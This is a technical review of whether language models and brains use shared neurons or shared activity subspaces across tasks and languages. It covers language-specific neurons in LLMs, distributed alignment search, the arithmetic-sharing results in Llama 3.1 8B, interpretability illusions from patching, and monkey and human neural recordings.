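In the Transfer Neurons study, neuron overlap mostly agrees with the destination of the activity, so the study is not a clean case of different neurons feeding one subspace. The inward neurons, which move activity toward a common region, overlap heavily across languages, while the outward neurons, which move it toward different regions, overlap less. Tezuka and Inoue suggest that neurons are more language-specific when the region they move activity toward is also more language-specific.

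The best candidates are the inward neurons that appear on only one list. The Japanese and Dutch lists share about 561 of their 1,000 neurons, which leaves about 439 that are only on the Japanese list and as many that are only on the Dutch one. Tezuka and Inoue always removed whole lists, so the effect of removing only these neurons is unknown. Some of them may also have narrowly missed the other language's top 1,000.

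Two neurons can also move activity towards the same centre while writing in different directions. Suppose the centre is $(1, 0, 0)$, Japanese activity is at $(1, 1, 0)$ and Dutch activity is at $(1, 0, 1)$. One neuron writes $(0, -1, 0)$ on Japanese text and another writes $(0, 0, -1)$ on Dutch text. Both bring the activity exactly to the centre and raise its cosine with the centre from 0.71 to 1, but their write directions are orthogonal. Each neuron removes the component specific to its language and adds nothing to a shared representation. The score doesn't show whether this happened or whether both neurons wrote along the first axis.

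There is better evidence that the middle layers share directions. If two languages represented meaning in orthogonal subspaces, the part of the activity that varies from sentence to sentence would have a dot product of zero between languages, and a translation would be about as similar to the original as an unrelated sentence. Translations are more similar than that, which indicates that at least some directions carry the same content in both languages. Tezuka and Inoue also found that translations share more nearest neighbours in the middle layers, but this is weaker evidence because the measure, like CKA, would give the same result if the two languages used orthogonal subspaces.

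To test whether the language-specific neurons feed these directions, researchers could record what the 439 neurons on each list write for matching sentences, subtract each language's average, and compute the principal angles between the two sets of outputs. Tezuka and Inoue did not compare write directions or subspaces in this way.

Removing the outward neurons gave a more suggestive result, because the models sometimes still answered the question but in the wrong language. For example, an Italian prompt could get a coherent answer in English, and a Japanese prompt could get an answer in Chinese. In these cases, the models still produced the content without neurons that help express it in a particular language, which would be surprising if each language had its own complete pathway. However, the evidence is informal. Tezuka and Inoue judged 50 texts per language themselves, using machine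 translation for the languages they did not know well, and many of Llama's answers were gibberish.

### Whether language-specific neurons help with tasks

If each language had its own pathway for solving problems, strengthening that language's neurons might improve a model's results in it. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), Mondal, Sen and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They trained the models on each of two tasks in English, then tested them in languages with weaker results. The tasks were XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and XQuAD, in which it finds the passage of a text that answers a question.

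At test time, they replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with fixed values, such as the neurons' average or 90th percentile on Wikipedia text in that language. On XNLI, no replacement raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and some lowered it considerably. Results on XQuAD were mixed. Training only the language-specific neurons within the MLP blocks didn't help either, and training random neurons worked equally well. But the attention layers were also trained in every version, so training the neurons may have had little to add.

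Setting the LAPE neurons to zero in Llama lowered XNLI accuracy by at most 1.5 points, but it reduced exact answers on XQuAD from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. On XQuAD the model must produce a piece of text in the language, rather than just one of three labels as on XNLI. The results fit the idea that these neurons matter more for producing a language than for reasoning about the meaning of text in it, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

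Mondal and colleagues suggest that replacing the neurons' activations with a fixed value failed because it erased information about the task that the neurons also carry. Later work partly supports this. Gurgurov and colleagues added a language's average activation to each neuron's current value instead of replacing it, and improved translation scores by up to 10%, though many other effects were small or neutral. They also used more languages and did not train the models on the tasks, so the change from replacing to adding may not be the only reason their results differed.

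The same neurons have a much clearer effect on which language a model uses. When Gurgurov and colleagues turned off the neurons for a question's language and strengthened those for a target language, Llama answered in the target language 42% of the time when they used the top 1% of neurons and 55% when they used the top 5%. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) found that amplification shifted probability towards the target language's answer in over 90% of cases on average. But on XWinograd, a test of commonsense reasoning, amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by only −0.8 to +1.3 points, depending on the model. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered it by 3.4 to 7.2 points.

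These results support a limited form of separation. The neurons that influence a model's choice of language differ between languages, but this doesn't mean each language has separate neurons for reasoning or recalling facts. The failed attempts to improve task performance don't prove that this processing is shared, either, since a crude intervention can fail for many reasons.

In *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the neurons that languages share. For each of 15 language pairs, they used overlapping neurons to choose a "bridge" language, which they named in the prompt. For example, a model might translate from Arabic to Hebrew by way of English. Naming a bridge language improved word translation by about 6% and reading comprehension by about 5% on average.

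Most of this gain seems to come from using a bridge language at all. On the 12 language pairs that did not already include English, choosing the bridge by neuron overlap improved Llama 3's word translation by an average of 9.8 points, compared with 8.9 for always using English. In Mistral, always using English helped more, with a gain of 5.0 points compared with 4.1. The method only changes the prompt, so its success doesn't show that the overlapping neurons carry information from one language to another.

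### A decoder for spoken, mimed and imagined speech

*Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* seems to offer a clearer case, in which different neurons in an early layer lead to shared ones later. It examined networks that reconstruct speech from recordings made by electrodes in one person's brain. The participant said 100 Mandarin sentences aloud, mimed them silently and imagined saying them. The decoder first passes the recordings through a convolutional layer with 64 neurons, which picks out short patterns in time. Recurrent layers with 512 outputs then combine information over longer periods.

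The researchers copied one neuron's activity at a time from the decoder's run on one version of a sentence, such as the spoken one, into its run on the mimed version. For each sentence, they noted which neuron improved the reconstruction most, and they ranked neurons by how often they came first. They then compared the top neurons for two sources, such as spoken and imagined speech, with mimed speech as the target both times. In the convolutional layer, the two lists overlapped no more than random lists would. In the recurrent layers, they overlapped roughly five to eight times as much as random lists, with a Jaccard index that typically settled around 0.3 to 0.4.

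Despite its title, the study did not test subspaces separately in either layer. It defines a causal subspace as the activation directions that directly affect the output, but its evidence for a shared one in the recurrent layers is the overlap between neuron lists. In the convolutional layer, the two sources might use the same directions or different ones, so the layer is not an established case of different neurons with a shared subspace.

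The low convolutional overlap is uncertain. Copying a single neuron changed the correlation between the reconstructed and real speech by only about 0.0001 on average, so small fluctuations could change the neurons' ranking and push the overlap towards chance. Comparing two rankings for the same source, each from half of the sentences, would show how reliable they are.

The chance level may also be too high. In an earlier study of the same decoder, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026) report 96 to 120 different top-ranked neurons in a convolutional layer that has only 64. They may have counted the same position separately in each model they trained for cross-validation. If the later study did the same with its six models, its lists came from 384 possible neurons, not 64. For lists of ten, the expected Jaccard index would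 then be about 0.013 instead of 0.085, and an overlap that seemed to be at chance would be well above it.

In Maghsoudi and Mishra's subspace tests, a "subspace" is a block of neurons or a period of time. In one test, they copied the activity of a chosen block of 16 of the 64 convolutional neurons from spoken speech into a run on imagined speech, and filled the other 48 with activity from a randomly chosen example. The reconstruction had a correlation of 0.67 with the real speech, compared with 0.56 when they copied a random block of 16. When they copied from imagined to spoken speech instead, the chosen block did no better than a random one. This is some evidence that particular neurons matter more than others, but it doesn't test whether different neurons carry information along the same direction.

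The recurrent layers receive the convolutional neurons' activity through input weights, just as later layers of a language model receive its neurons' outputs. Researchers could therefore compare what each source's top convolutional neurons contribute to the recurrent layers. If two largely different groups of neurons made contributions that varied along the same directions, and removing those directions disrupted transfer from both sources, the decoder would be an example of different neurons feeding one subspace.

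## Same neurons, different directions: brain recordings and language models

Brain recordings provide some of the clearest cases of two processes sharing neurons but using different directions. Many neurons in a monkey's motor cortex fire both while it prepares to move its arm and while it moves it. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) compared the neurons and the subspaces involved in the two phases.

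### Preparing and making a reach

Two monkeys touched the centre of a screen, saw a target in one of eight positions around it, and waited for a signal before reaching for the target. Elsayed and colleagues recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in the other. They compared the neurons' activity during 300 milliseconds of preparation with their activity during 300 milliseconds of movement.

To find out whether the phases used different neurons, they measured how much each neuron's firing rate varied with the direction of the reach in each phase. They combined the two values into an index that is positive for neurons that favour preparation, negative for those that favour movement, and zero for a typical balance. If there were two separate populations, the distribution of the index would have two peaks. It had one, near zero, and Hartigan's dip test, which checks for multiple peaks, found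 no sign of a second (P = 0.89 and 0.48). Neurons with strong activity in only one phase were rare.

This test differs from comparing top-neuron sets. Suppose a neuron's response strength in one phase is unrelated to its response strength in the other, and both vary smoothly across neurons. The distribution of the index would have a single peak, but the top 10% of neurons for each phase would have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.05. Short lists can therefore have low overlap even without two distinct groups of neurons. Studies of language models could plot a similar index to see whether their lists come from separate populations or from the two ends of a continuum.

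To compare the subspaces, Elsayed and colleagues ran PCA on each phase. The top ten components from each phase captured much of the variance in that phase and very little in the other, so the alignment index was close to zero in both monkeys. Ten random directions among about 100 neurons would also give an index of only around 0.1, so the researchers drew 10,000 samples of random subspaces matched to the covariance of the recorded activity. The measured index was significantly lower than this baseline (P < 0.001), which is much better evidence than a low index alone that the two phases use different directions.

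The relationships between neurons also changed between preparation and movement. Neurons that preferred the same reach directions during preparation did not reliably do so during movement, and correlations between neurons in one phase explained only about 10% of the variation in their correlations in the other. The result was just as strong among neurons that responded strongly to direction in both phases, so it did not come from one group of neurons falling silent as another became active.

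These results concern only activity that varies with reach direction. At each moment, Elsayed and colleagues subtracted each neuron's average over the eight reach directions, which removes any signal common to all reaches. The two phases could still share a direction in neural activity space that carries such a signal.

### Separate subspaces joined by a linear map

Orthogonal subspaces can still be closely related. Let $u$ and $v$ be orthogonal directions of length 1, and suppose that preparation for reach $j$ produces the activity $s_j u$. If movement then produces $m s_j v$, where $m$ is the same for every reach, a single matrix turns one into the other:

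$$(m\,v u^\top)(s_j u) = m s_j v$$

Elsayed and colleagues call this arrangement "orthogonal but linked". The two phases use different directions, but the strength along $v$ has a consistent relationship with $s_j$, which it would not have if the phases were independent.

To test for a link, the researchers found two preparatory dimensions and four movement dimensions, all orthogonal. Each set captured about 70% of the variance in its own phase. A linear map from the preparatory activity before the signal predicted the movement activity 100 milliseconds after the reach began, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other. It also predicted reaches that the researchers had left out of the fit.

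This fit shows that the arrangements of the eight reaches in the preparatory and movement subspaces are related, but it does not prove that preparatory activity produces movement activity. Both depend on the target's position, so they could be linearly related even if each represented that position separately. The timing provides some additional support, because after the signal to reach, differences between targets faded from the preparatory subspace as they appeared in the movement subspace.

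The arrangement would let the brain prepare a movement without starting it, since activity along $u$ doesn't affect muscles that respond only to activity along $v$. Other solutions are also possible. Elsayed and colleagues simulated four earlier models of motor cortex, and in all of them the two phases overlapped more than in the monkeys. Two of these models were recurrent neural networks, in which each unit's activity feeds back into the network.

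If preparation drives movement, the preparation and movement subspaces are successive stages of one process. Orthogonal subspaces are therefore not enough to show that two tasks have separate pathways, because activity in one subspace may drive activity in the other.

### A colour subspace that two tasks share

Neurons with mixed roles can also support a shared subspace. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to switch between three tasks. In each task, the monkey saw a coloured shape and looked towards one of four targets.

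| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it looked |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

C1 therefore combines the colour judgement of C2 with the eye movements of S1. To test whether the brain reuses these parts, the researchers used cross-task decoding. They trained a linear classifier to tell red from green using neural activity in C2, then tested it on activity in C1 without retraining. If the two tasks represented colour along orthogonal directions, the classifier would do no better than guessing.

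In the lateral prefrontal cortex, where the researchers recorded 480 neurons, the classifier worked both from C2 to C1 and from C1 to C2. Since the two tasks require different eye movements for the same colour, the classifier could not have succeeded just by detecting the planned movement.

Elsewhere, the colour representations were more specific to each task. Transfer was weaker in the frontal eye fields, parietal cortex and inferior temporal cortex. The striatum showed no significant transfer, although a classifier trained and tested on the same task could read colour there. Individual neurons in all five regions had mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to several task variables. Mixed selectivity alone is therefore not enough to determine whether two tasks share a subspace.

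The comparison between regions is less certain than the result for the prefrontal cortex. The other regions had 64 to 239 recorded neurons each, and weak transfer is harder to detect in a smaller sample. Transferable colour information appeared later than task-specific information in three of these regions, but a weaker signal would take longer to reach statistical significance anyway.

Tafazoli and colleagues also tested for neuron overlap by comparing the number of neurons that represented both variables in a pair, such as task identity and reward, with the number expected from random selection. This test does not compare the neurons that represent colour in C1 with those that represent it in C2, which would be the closest equivalent to comparing top-neuron sets for two tasks.

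The shared colour signal also changed with experience. The monkeys had to work out from rewards, without a cue, which task was in effect. In C1 blocks where they had most recently used the same eye movements for the shape task, the accuracy of the colour classifier from C2 rose from 64% to 69% as they learned that colour now mattered. The increase is small and only just significant (P = 0.048), but it suggests that the measured overlap between two tasks can depend on how well the animal knows which one it is doing.

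### What cross-task decoding can show

A classifier can transfer even when two tasks use noticeably different directions. Suppose red and green produce activity at $+m$ and $-m$ along one direction, with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. If we apply a classifier trained on another direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the first, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m\cos\theta}{\sigma}\right)$$

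where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The formula assumes that each task's average activity is zero.

| Angle between the two directions | Accuracy with a weak signal ($m/\sigma = 1$) | Accuracy with a strong signal ($m/\sigma = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60° | 69% | 93% |
| 80° | 57% | 70% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 120° | 31% | 7% |

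With a strong signal, directions 60 degrees apart still give 93% transfer accuracy. Above-chance transfer therefore shows that two directions are not orthogonal, but not that they are the same. Comparing transfer accuracy with accuracy on the original task gives a better idea of the angle, and measuring the angle between the two classifiers is more direct. Tafazoli and colleagues also measured this angle and found that the colour directions for C1 and C2 became more aligned as the monkeys discovered that they were doing C1.

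Accuracy well below 50% also indicates a shared direction, but with the sign reversed. A classifier that is wrong 93% of the time still separates the two classes along the relevant direction, but with their labels swapped.

A classifier's failure to transfer between phases is harder to interpret. It would fail if the two phases encoded colour along orthogonal directions, but also if average activity shifted so that both colours fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold. Orthogonal codes can also be linked, in which case a linear map could predict one phase's activity from the other's even though the classifier fails to transfer.

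### Maps of self and others in the hippocampus

*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* applied the methods from the motor cortex study to people playing a video game. The 21 participants used a joystick to chase one or two moving prey, and some also had to escape a predator. The study recorded 726 neurons and estimated how each neuron's firing rate depended on each character's position on the screen.

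About 29% of the neurons tracked the player's own position, 26% tracked the prey the player was chasing, and 19% tracked the other prey. If these properties were independent, about 1.5% of neurons would track all three positions, but 10.5% did. This excess does not necessarily mean that the maps share a function, since position tuning may be easier to detect in some neurons than in others. But the neurons showed no sign of forming separate populations, since the distribution of their preference index had a single peak for every pair of characters (dip test P = 0.99).

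The subspaces overlapped little. The top ten components for the player's own position captured 71% of the variance in the self maps but only 10 to 13% of the variance in the maps for prey and predators. The alignment indices were between 0.12 and 0.17, lower than expected by chance.

Noise may account for part of this separation. Neurons' maps for self and for the chased prey had an average similarity of 0.13, but the ceiling estimated from split data was only 0.22. The study also compared how the neurons varied together for self and for each prey. These patterns matched about as well as two halves of the self data matched each other. The study treats the match between the halves as a noise floor, but two estimates of the same map should match better than maps of different characters. If they match only slightly better, the recordings may be too noisy to show how separate the subspaces are.

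Classifiers transferred between the maps despite the low alignment. A classifier trained to tell left from right using activity related to the player's own position was 73% accurate for the chased prey and 32% accurate for the other prey, which indicates a reversed direction. This is compatible with low alignment because the alignment index summarises ten dimensions, while the classifier needs only one. But some of the transfer might come from the game rather than from how neurons represent space, because a player is likely to be on the same side of the screen as the chased prey and could often be on the opposite side from the other prey.

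In their review *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) conclude that near-orthogonal population activity does not require distinct classes of neurons. The motor cortex results strongly support this view, and the hippocampal results support it more weakly because of the noise.

### The same comparison in artificial networks

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* tested units and subspaces in the same recurrent networks. Each network had 256 units and learned 11 simple cognitive tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The study looked for a set of units, or a subspace, whose removal would disrupt one of these two tasks but not the other.

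It scored each attempt as the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops. A score of 1 is a perfect double dissociation, and negative scores count as zero. In networks whose units use softplus, a smooth function that never gives negative values, removing selected units scored 0.59, and removing directions found by a rotation scored 0.73. In networks whose units use tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, removing units scored 0.00. Optimising the choice of units raised this only to 0.08, but removing rotated directions scored 0.37.

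This difference is expected because non-negative activity patterns can be orthogonal only if they involve different neurons. Gated neurons, like tanh units, can take negative values, so low neuron overlap may be a poorer guide to separation in current language models than in networks with non-negative units. This is still a hypothesis, because tanh and gated neurons differ in other ways.

The same study's language-model results are less relevant to neuron overlap. The study averaged a late hidden state over the tokens in each sentence, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and looked for one part that captured grammatical structure and another that captured meaning. It judged each part by whether sentences with similar activity shared the intended property. In one model, selecting single coordinates gave selectivity scores of 0.33 for syntax and 0.16 for meaning, while a rotation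 gave 0.85 and 0.67.

However, these coordinates are axes of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, so there is little reason to expect syntax or meaning to line up with them. The training method also forces the two parts into separate blocks of coordinates after the rotation. The high scores show that such a division can isolate each property well, but not that the model keeps the two apart. For the language models, the study measured similarity between sentences and did not remove either part to see how the model's behaviour changed.

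### Familiar and new tasks in near-orthogonal subspaces

A language model can recognise a task it saw in training or work out a new one from examples in the prompt. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied these two abilities by training small transformers on artificial sequences. In one experiment, each sequence was a series of rolls of a biased die, and the model had to infer the bias to predict the next roll. The other experiments used examples of a linear relationship and sequences from Markov chains, in which each number depends on the one before.

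Three familiar tasks, such as three particular dice, made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rarer tasks made up the rest. For each familiar task, Yan and colleagues averaged the hidden states and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that task. On a familiar sequence, the hidden state was a mixture of these directions, with weights close to the probability of each task given the sequence so far.

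Hidden states for new tasks initially had a large component in the subspace of these familiar directions. When training included enough rare tasks, this component shrank almost to zero. The final value is weak evidence by itself. Three directions that sum to zero span at most a plane, and a random direction in the model's 128-dimensional stream would have only about 1.6% of its squared length in that plane. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this. The decline during training and their interventions are more informative.

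They removed either the familiar-task subspace or another subspace at right angles to it, then measured what percentage of the benefit from earlier items in the sequence the model lost. Values above 100% mean that the model predicted worse than it did without those items.

| Sequences | Familiar-task subspace removed: loss on familiar tasks | Familiar-task subspace removed: loss on new tasks | Orthogonal subspace removed: loss on familiar tasks | Orthogonal subspace removed: loss on new tasks |
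|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear relationships | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing random subspaces of the same size as the orthogonal one had little effect on new tasks, so this is a strong double dissociation between directions. The researchers looked for the second subspace only among directions orthogonal to the first, so they imposed its exact orthogonality rather than discovering it. They found that such a subspace carries nearly everything the model needs for new tasks.

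The evidence from pretrained models is more limited. Yan and colleagues gave 12 of them familiar word tasks, such as finding antonyms, and unnatural variants of these tasks. In all but one model, hidden states for the variants were nearly orthogonal to the familiar-task subspace. The researchers did not intervene on these models to test whether the separation matters.

They also worked only with hidden states and did not measure neuron overlap. The result shows separate directions for the familiar and new tasks, but the tasks might use the same MLP neurons, different ones or partly overlapping sets.

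### A language model that shares both

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that different tasks shared both neurons and subspaces in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model to add numbers and to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?", along with similar ones about weekdays and hours. For each task, they trained a search procedure to find a small subspace of the residual stream where patching changed the answer as expected.

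For each task, they then selected the layer 18 neurons with more than 16% of their write direction's squared length in the subspace for the task's answer. This gave 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons for addition, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All the neurons selected for months, weekdays and hours were also selected for addition, except one hours neuron. The Jaccard index with addition was therefore 0.57 for months, 0.54 for weekdays and 0.86 for hours.

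These overlaps depend on the subspaces, because the researchers used each task's subspace to choose its neurons. Tasks with similar subspaces will therefore have similar sets of neurons. But other results support a shared mechanism. The neurons had similar activity patterns across tasks, and setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Patching activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months also tended to make the model answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14.

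Feucht and colleagues also found two neurons that write along almost the same line, with a cosine of 0.997. One is active for odd sums and the other for even sums. Their activations have opposite signs, so they push the stream in opposite directions along that line, and together they encode whether the sum is odd or even.

No study appears to have shown the motor cortex pattern in a language model yet, with two tasks using the same MLP neurons along orthogonal directions. To test for it, researchers could start with Han and colleagues' neuron lists and pick two tasks that share many top neurons. They could then record the hidden-layer activity, subtract each task's average, and compare the alignment index with a covariance-matched baseline. Choosing the neurons by attribution and the subspaces by activity would keep the two measurements separate, which Feucht and colleagues' method does not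 do.

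## Testing whether tasks use a shared subspace by intervention

Two tasks can produce activity in the same subspace even if no later layer uses it. Suppose two neurons in an MLP block write in opposite directions, and both tasks raise and lower the neurons' activations together. The tasks' hidden-layer activity then varies along the same direction, so the principal angle between their subspaces is zero. But the neurons' outputs cancel, so none of this activity reaches the residual stream.

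Many dimensions of a network's activity can have no effect on its output. Each MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so at least 10,240 dimensions of hidden-layer activity have no effect on the block's output. Some directions in the stream can also have no effect on later layers. This is why Shi and colleagues require an intervention for their stronger claims about a feature. To show that two tasks use a shared subspace, researchers have to change the activity in it and measure the effect on both tasks.

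### What each intervention predicts

Suppose researchers have found task A's top neurons and the subspace of the residual stream that those neurons write to. They can ablate the neurons, erase the subspace by replacing its activity with the average, or copy the subspace's activity from a run on task A into a run on task B. The table gives the expected effect of each intervention on task B.

| How the tasks are arranged | Ablating A's neurons | Erasing A's subspace | Copying A's activity into B |
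|---|---|---|---|
| Different neurons, separate subspaces | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Different neurons, one shared subspace | Little effect | B fails | B's answer follows A's |
| Same neurons, orthogonal directions | B fails | Little effect | Little effect |
| Same neurons, one shared subspace | B fails | B fails | B's answer follows A's |

If tasks A and B use different neurons, ablating A's neurons spares B whether or not the tasks share a subspace, so a double dissociation between neuron lists is compatible with a shared subspace. This applies to the ablations by Han and colleagues, which did far more harm within domains than across them. Their result still shows that the tasks need different units, which is useful for disabling one ability while keeping another, but it doesn't show whether those units contribute to a common representation.

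Researchers have to erase the subspace at a layer after both groups of neurons have written to it and before later layers have read it. They also need an unrelated third task, because erasing directions that the model uses for everything would harm every task, including A and B.

Erasure doesn't show that the tasks use the subspace in the same way. If task A represents the size of a number along a direction that task B uses for the tone of a review, erasing that direction would harm both tasks, although they share no information. Copying activity from A to B is a stricter test, because if they use the subspace in the same way, B's answer should change in a way that researchers can predict from A's prompt.

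### Distributed alignment search

The directions that PCA finds may not affect the answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns a subspace by patching. Feucht and colleagues used it to find the subspaces that Llama 3.1 8B uses for arithmetic.

Researchers first hypothesize that the model represents a particular variable, such as the starting month in "what month is two months after April?" They run the model on this prompt and a second one, "what month is six months after October?" If they copy only the starting month from the second run into the first, the model should answer "December", two months after October. December is not the correct answer to either prompt, so the model can't produce it by repeating its original answer to one of them.

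Let $h_o$ be the residual stream vector for the original prompt and $h_c$ the vector for the second prompt at the same layer. The columns of $R$ are an orthonormal basis of the subspace. The patched vector is

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

The part in brackets is the difference between the two runs within the subspace, and everything outside the subspace stays the same. For example, suppose the subspace is the single direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, with $h_o = (2, 1, 3)$ and $h_c = (1, 3, 0)$. The activity along this direction is 2 in $h_o$ and 3 in $h_c$, so the patch adds one unit of the direction to $h_o$ and gives $(2.6, 1.8, 3)$.

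DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to make the patched model give the predicted answer as often as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches that produce the predicted answer.

Feucht and colleagues trained DAS separately for addition, months, weekdays and hours. For each task, they used 3,584 prompt pairs for training and 512 for testing, all drawn from prompts the model answers correctly. They looked for three variables at the last token: the starting value, the amount to add and the result.

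The MLP block in layer 18 stood out in all four tasks. Just before this block, patching the starting month worked 93% of the time, and patching the number of months to add worked 98% of the time. Just after it, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while patching the result worked 85% of the time. For weekdays, hours and addition, patching the result after this block worked 94% to 98% of the time. The separation of the two inputs was much weaker for addition, at 62% and 64%.

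### One addition mechanism for four tasks

The subspaces for the result also aligned across tasks. Feucht and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of subspaces as the average cosine of their principal angles, and compared it with the overlap between 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. The overlap rose far above the random level around layers 16 to 20.

Random subspaces are a weak comparison here, because Feucht and colleagues started each DAS search within the main directions of the model's activity. Even unrelated DAS subspaces might therefore overlap more than random ones. The rise near layer 18 is harder to explain this way, because the searches at other layers began within those directions too.

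Next, they patched activity between tasks, using the combined span of both tasks' result subspaces. At layer 18, patches from addition (such as the one from "6 + 8 =" that produced "February") gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, the patches were about as accurate as the unmodified model on comparable questions.

Copying activity in the other direction, from month questions into addition prompts, revealed sums that the model never outputs. Activity from "what month is six months after August?" made the model output 14 on an addition prompt, and it never raised the probability of a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, so the patch carried the sum rather than the name of the month. When the model gave the wrong month, the patch still produced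 the correct sum 63% of the time. For example, the model answered incorrectly for twenty months after October, but the patch produced 30. These errors seem to arise later, when the model converts the sum into a month.

Overall, patches from months into addition gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time, but only if we also count answers that were too large by exactly 100, which Feucht and colleagues call echoes. The way the model represents numbers may explain these echoes. It places each number on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 4 and 14 fall on the same point. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall on the same point of every circle. The model must use something else to tell them apart in ordinary addition, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that it leaves out the hundreds when it reasons about months because the sums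 are always small.

The weekday results fit less well. Patches from weekdays into addition produced sums that were too large by four, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Feucht and colleagues noticed this shift only after running the experiment. The same shift then predicted the results of patching from addition into weekdays reasonably well, which is some evidence that it is real. They acknowledge that they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

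Patching the combined span is also a looser test than patching one task's subspace. Because it replaces activity in both tasks' directions, the patch would work even if months and addition used separate directions, as long as later layers could read a sum from either. The overlap between the subspaces makes this less likely. So does another experiment, in which Feucht and colleagues fitted the circles' directions using only addition prompts. Moving activity along these directions changed the answers for months, weekdays and hours as predicted on average, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the results for individual prompts were noisy.

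### Agreement with the neurons

Feucht and colleagues also tested the 28 addition neurons in layer 18, which include all those selected for months and weekdays. The table shows the results of setting these 28 to zero, and of keeping only these 28 and setting the block's other 14,308 neurons to zero. For months, weekdays and hours, the table covers questions that add up to one full cycle, such as 12 months.

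| Task | Unmodified model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in this block | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The neurons and subspaces agree partly because Feucht and colleagues used the subspaces to choose the neurons, with a threshold set by eye. But this choice didn't guarantee that removing the neurons would lower accuracy so much, or that the rest of the block would be nearly dispensable. Removing the neurons also lowered accuracy on questions with different wording, such as one about the time of a flight, though usually by less.

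These results are much stronger together than separately. Overlap between subspaces could come from activity that doesn't affect the model's output, but patching such activity wouldn't turn 14 into February. Patching could work by a route that the model doesn't normally use, but the ablations disrupt ordinary runs without copying anything in. An ablation can also do harm by removing neurons that only offset the effects of others. If that were the main role of the 28 neurons, silencing the other neurons in the block should also have done great damage, yet it lowered performance on addition by only 8 points.

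This case shows how to test for a shared subspace, but it isn't an example of separate neurons feeding into one, because the tasks also share neurons.

### A patch that creates its own pathway

The main objection to this kind of evidence is that patching a learned subspace can create the effect that it seems to reveal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network of three hidden units. Its input is a number $x$, its hidden activity is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output is

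$$0 \times x + 2 \times 0 + 1 \times x = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

Suppose we now patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$, from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1. The hidden activity changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as in a normal run with an input of 5. The patch succeeds even though neither unit carries the signal to the output in a normal run. The first unit's activity differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which affects the output.

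Erasing a subspace can mislead in the same way. If we set activity along this direction to zero when the input is 1, the hidden activity becomes $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and the output falls from 1 to 0. A researcher would conclude that the network needs the direction. The prediction that erasing a shared subspace harms both tasks therefore requires the same caution as patching.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people and then say that one gave something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name, such as "Mary" if John is the giver. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to avoid, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one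 direction for the signal in the block's hidden layer and another in the residual stream. In the table, a shift of 100% means the patch removed the model's average preference for the right name.

| Patched activity | Shift in preference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the hidden layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of that direction that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
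| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
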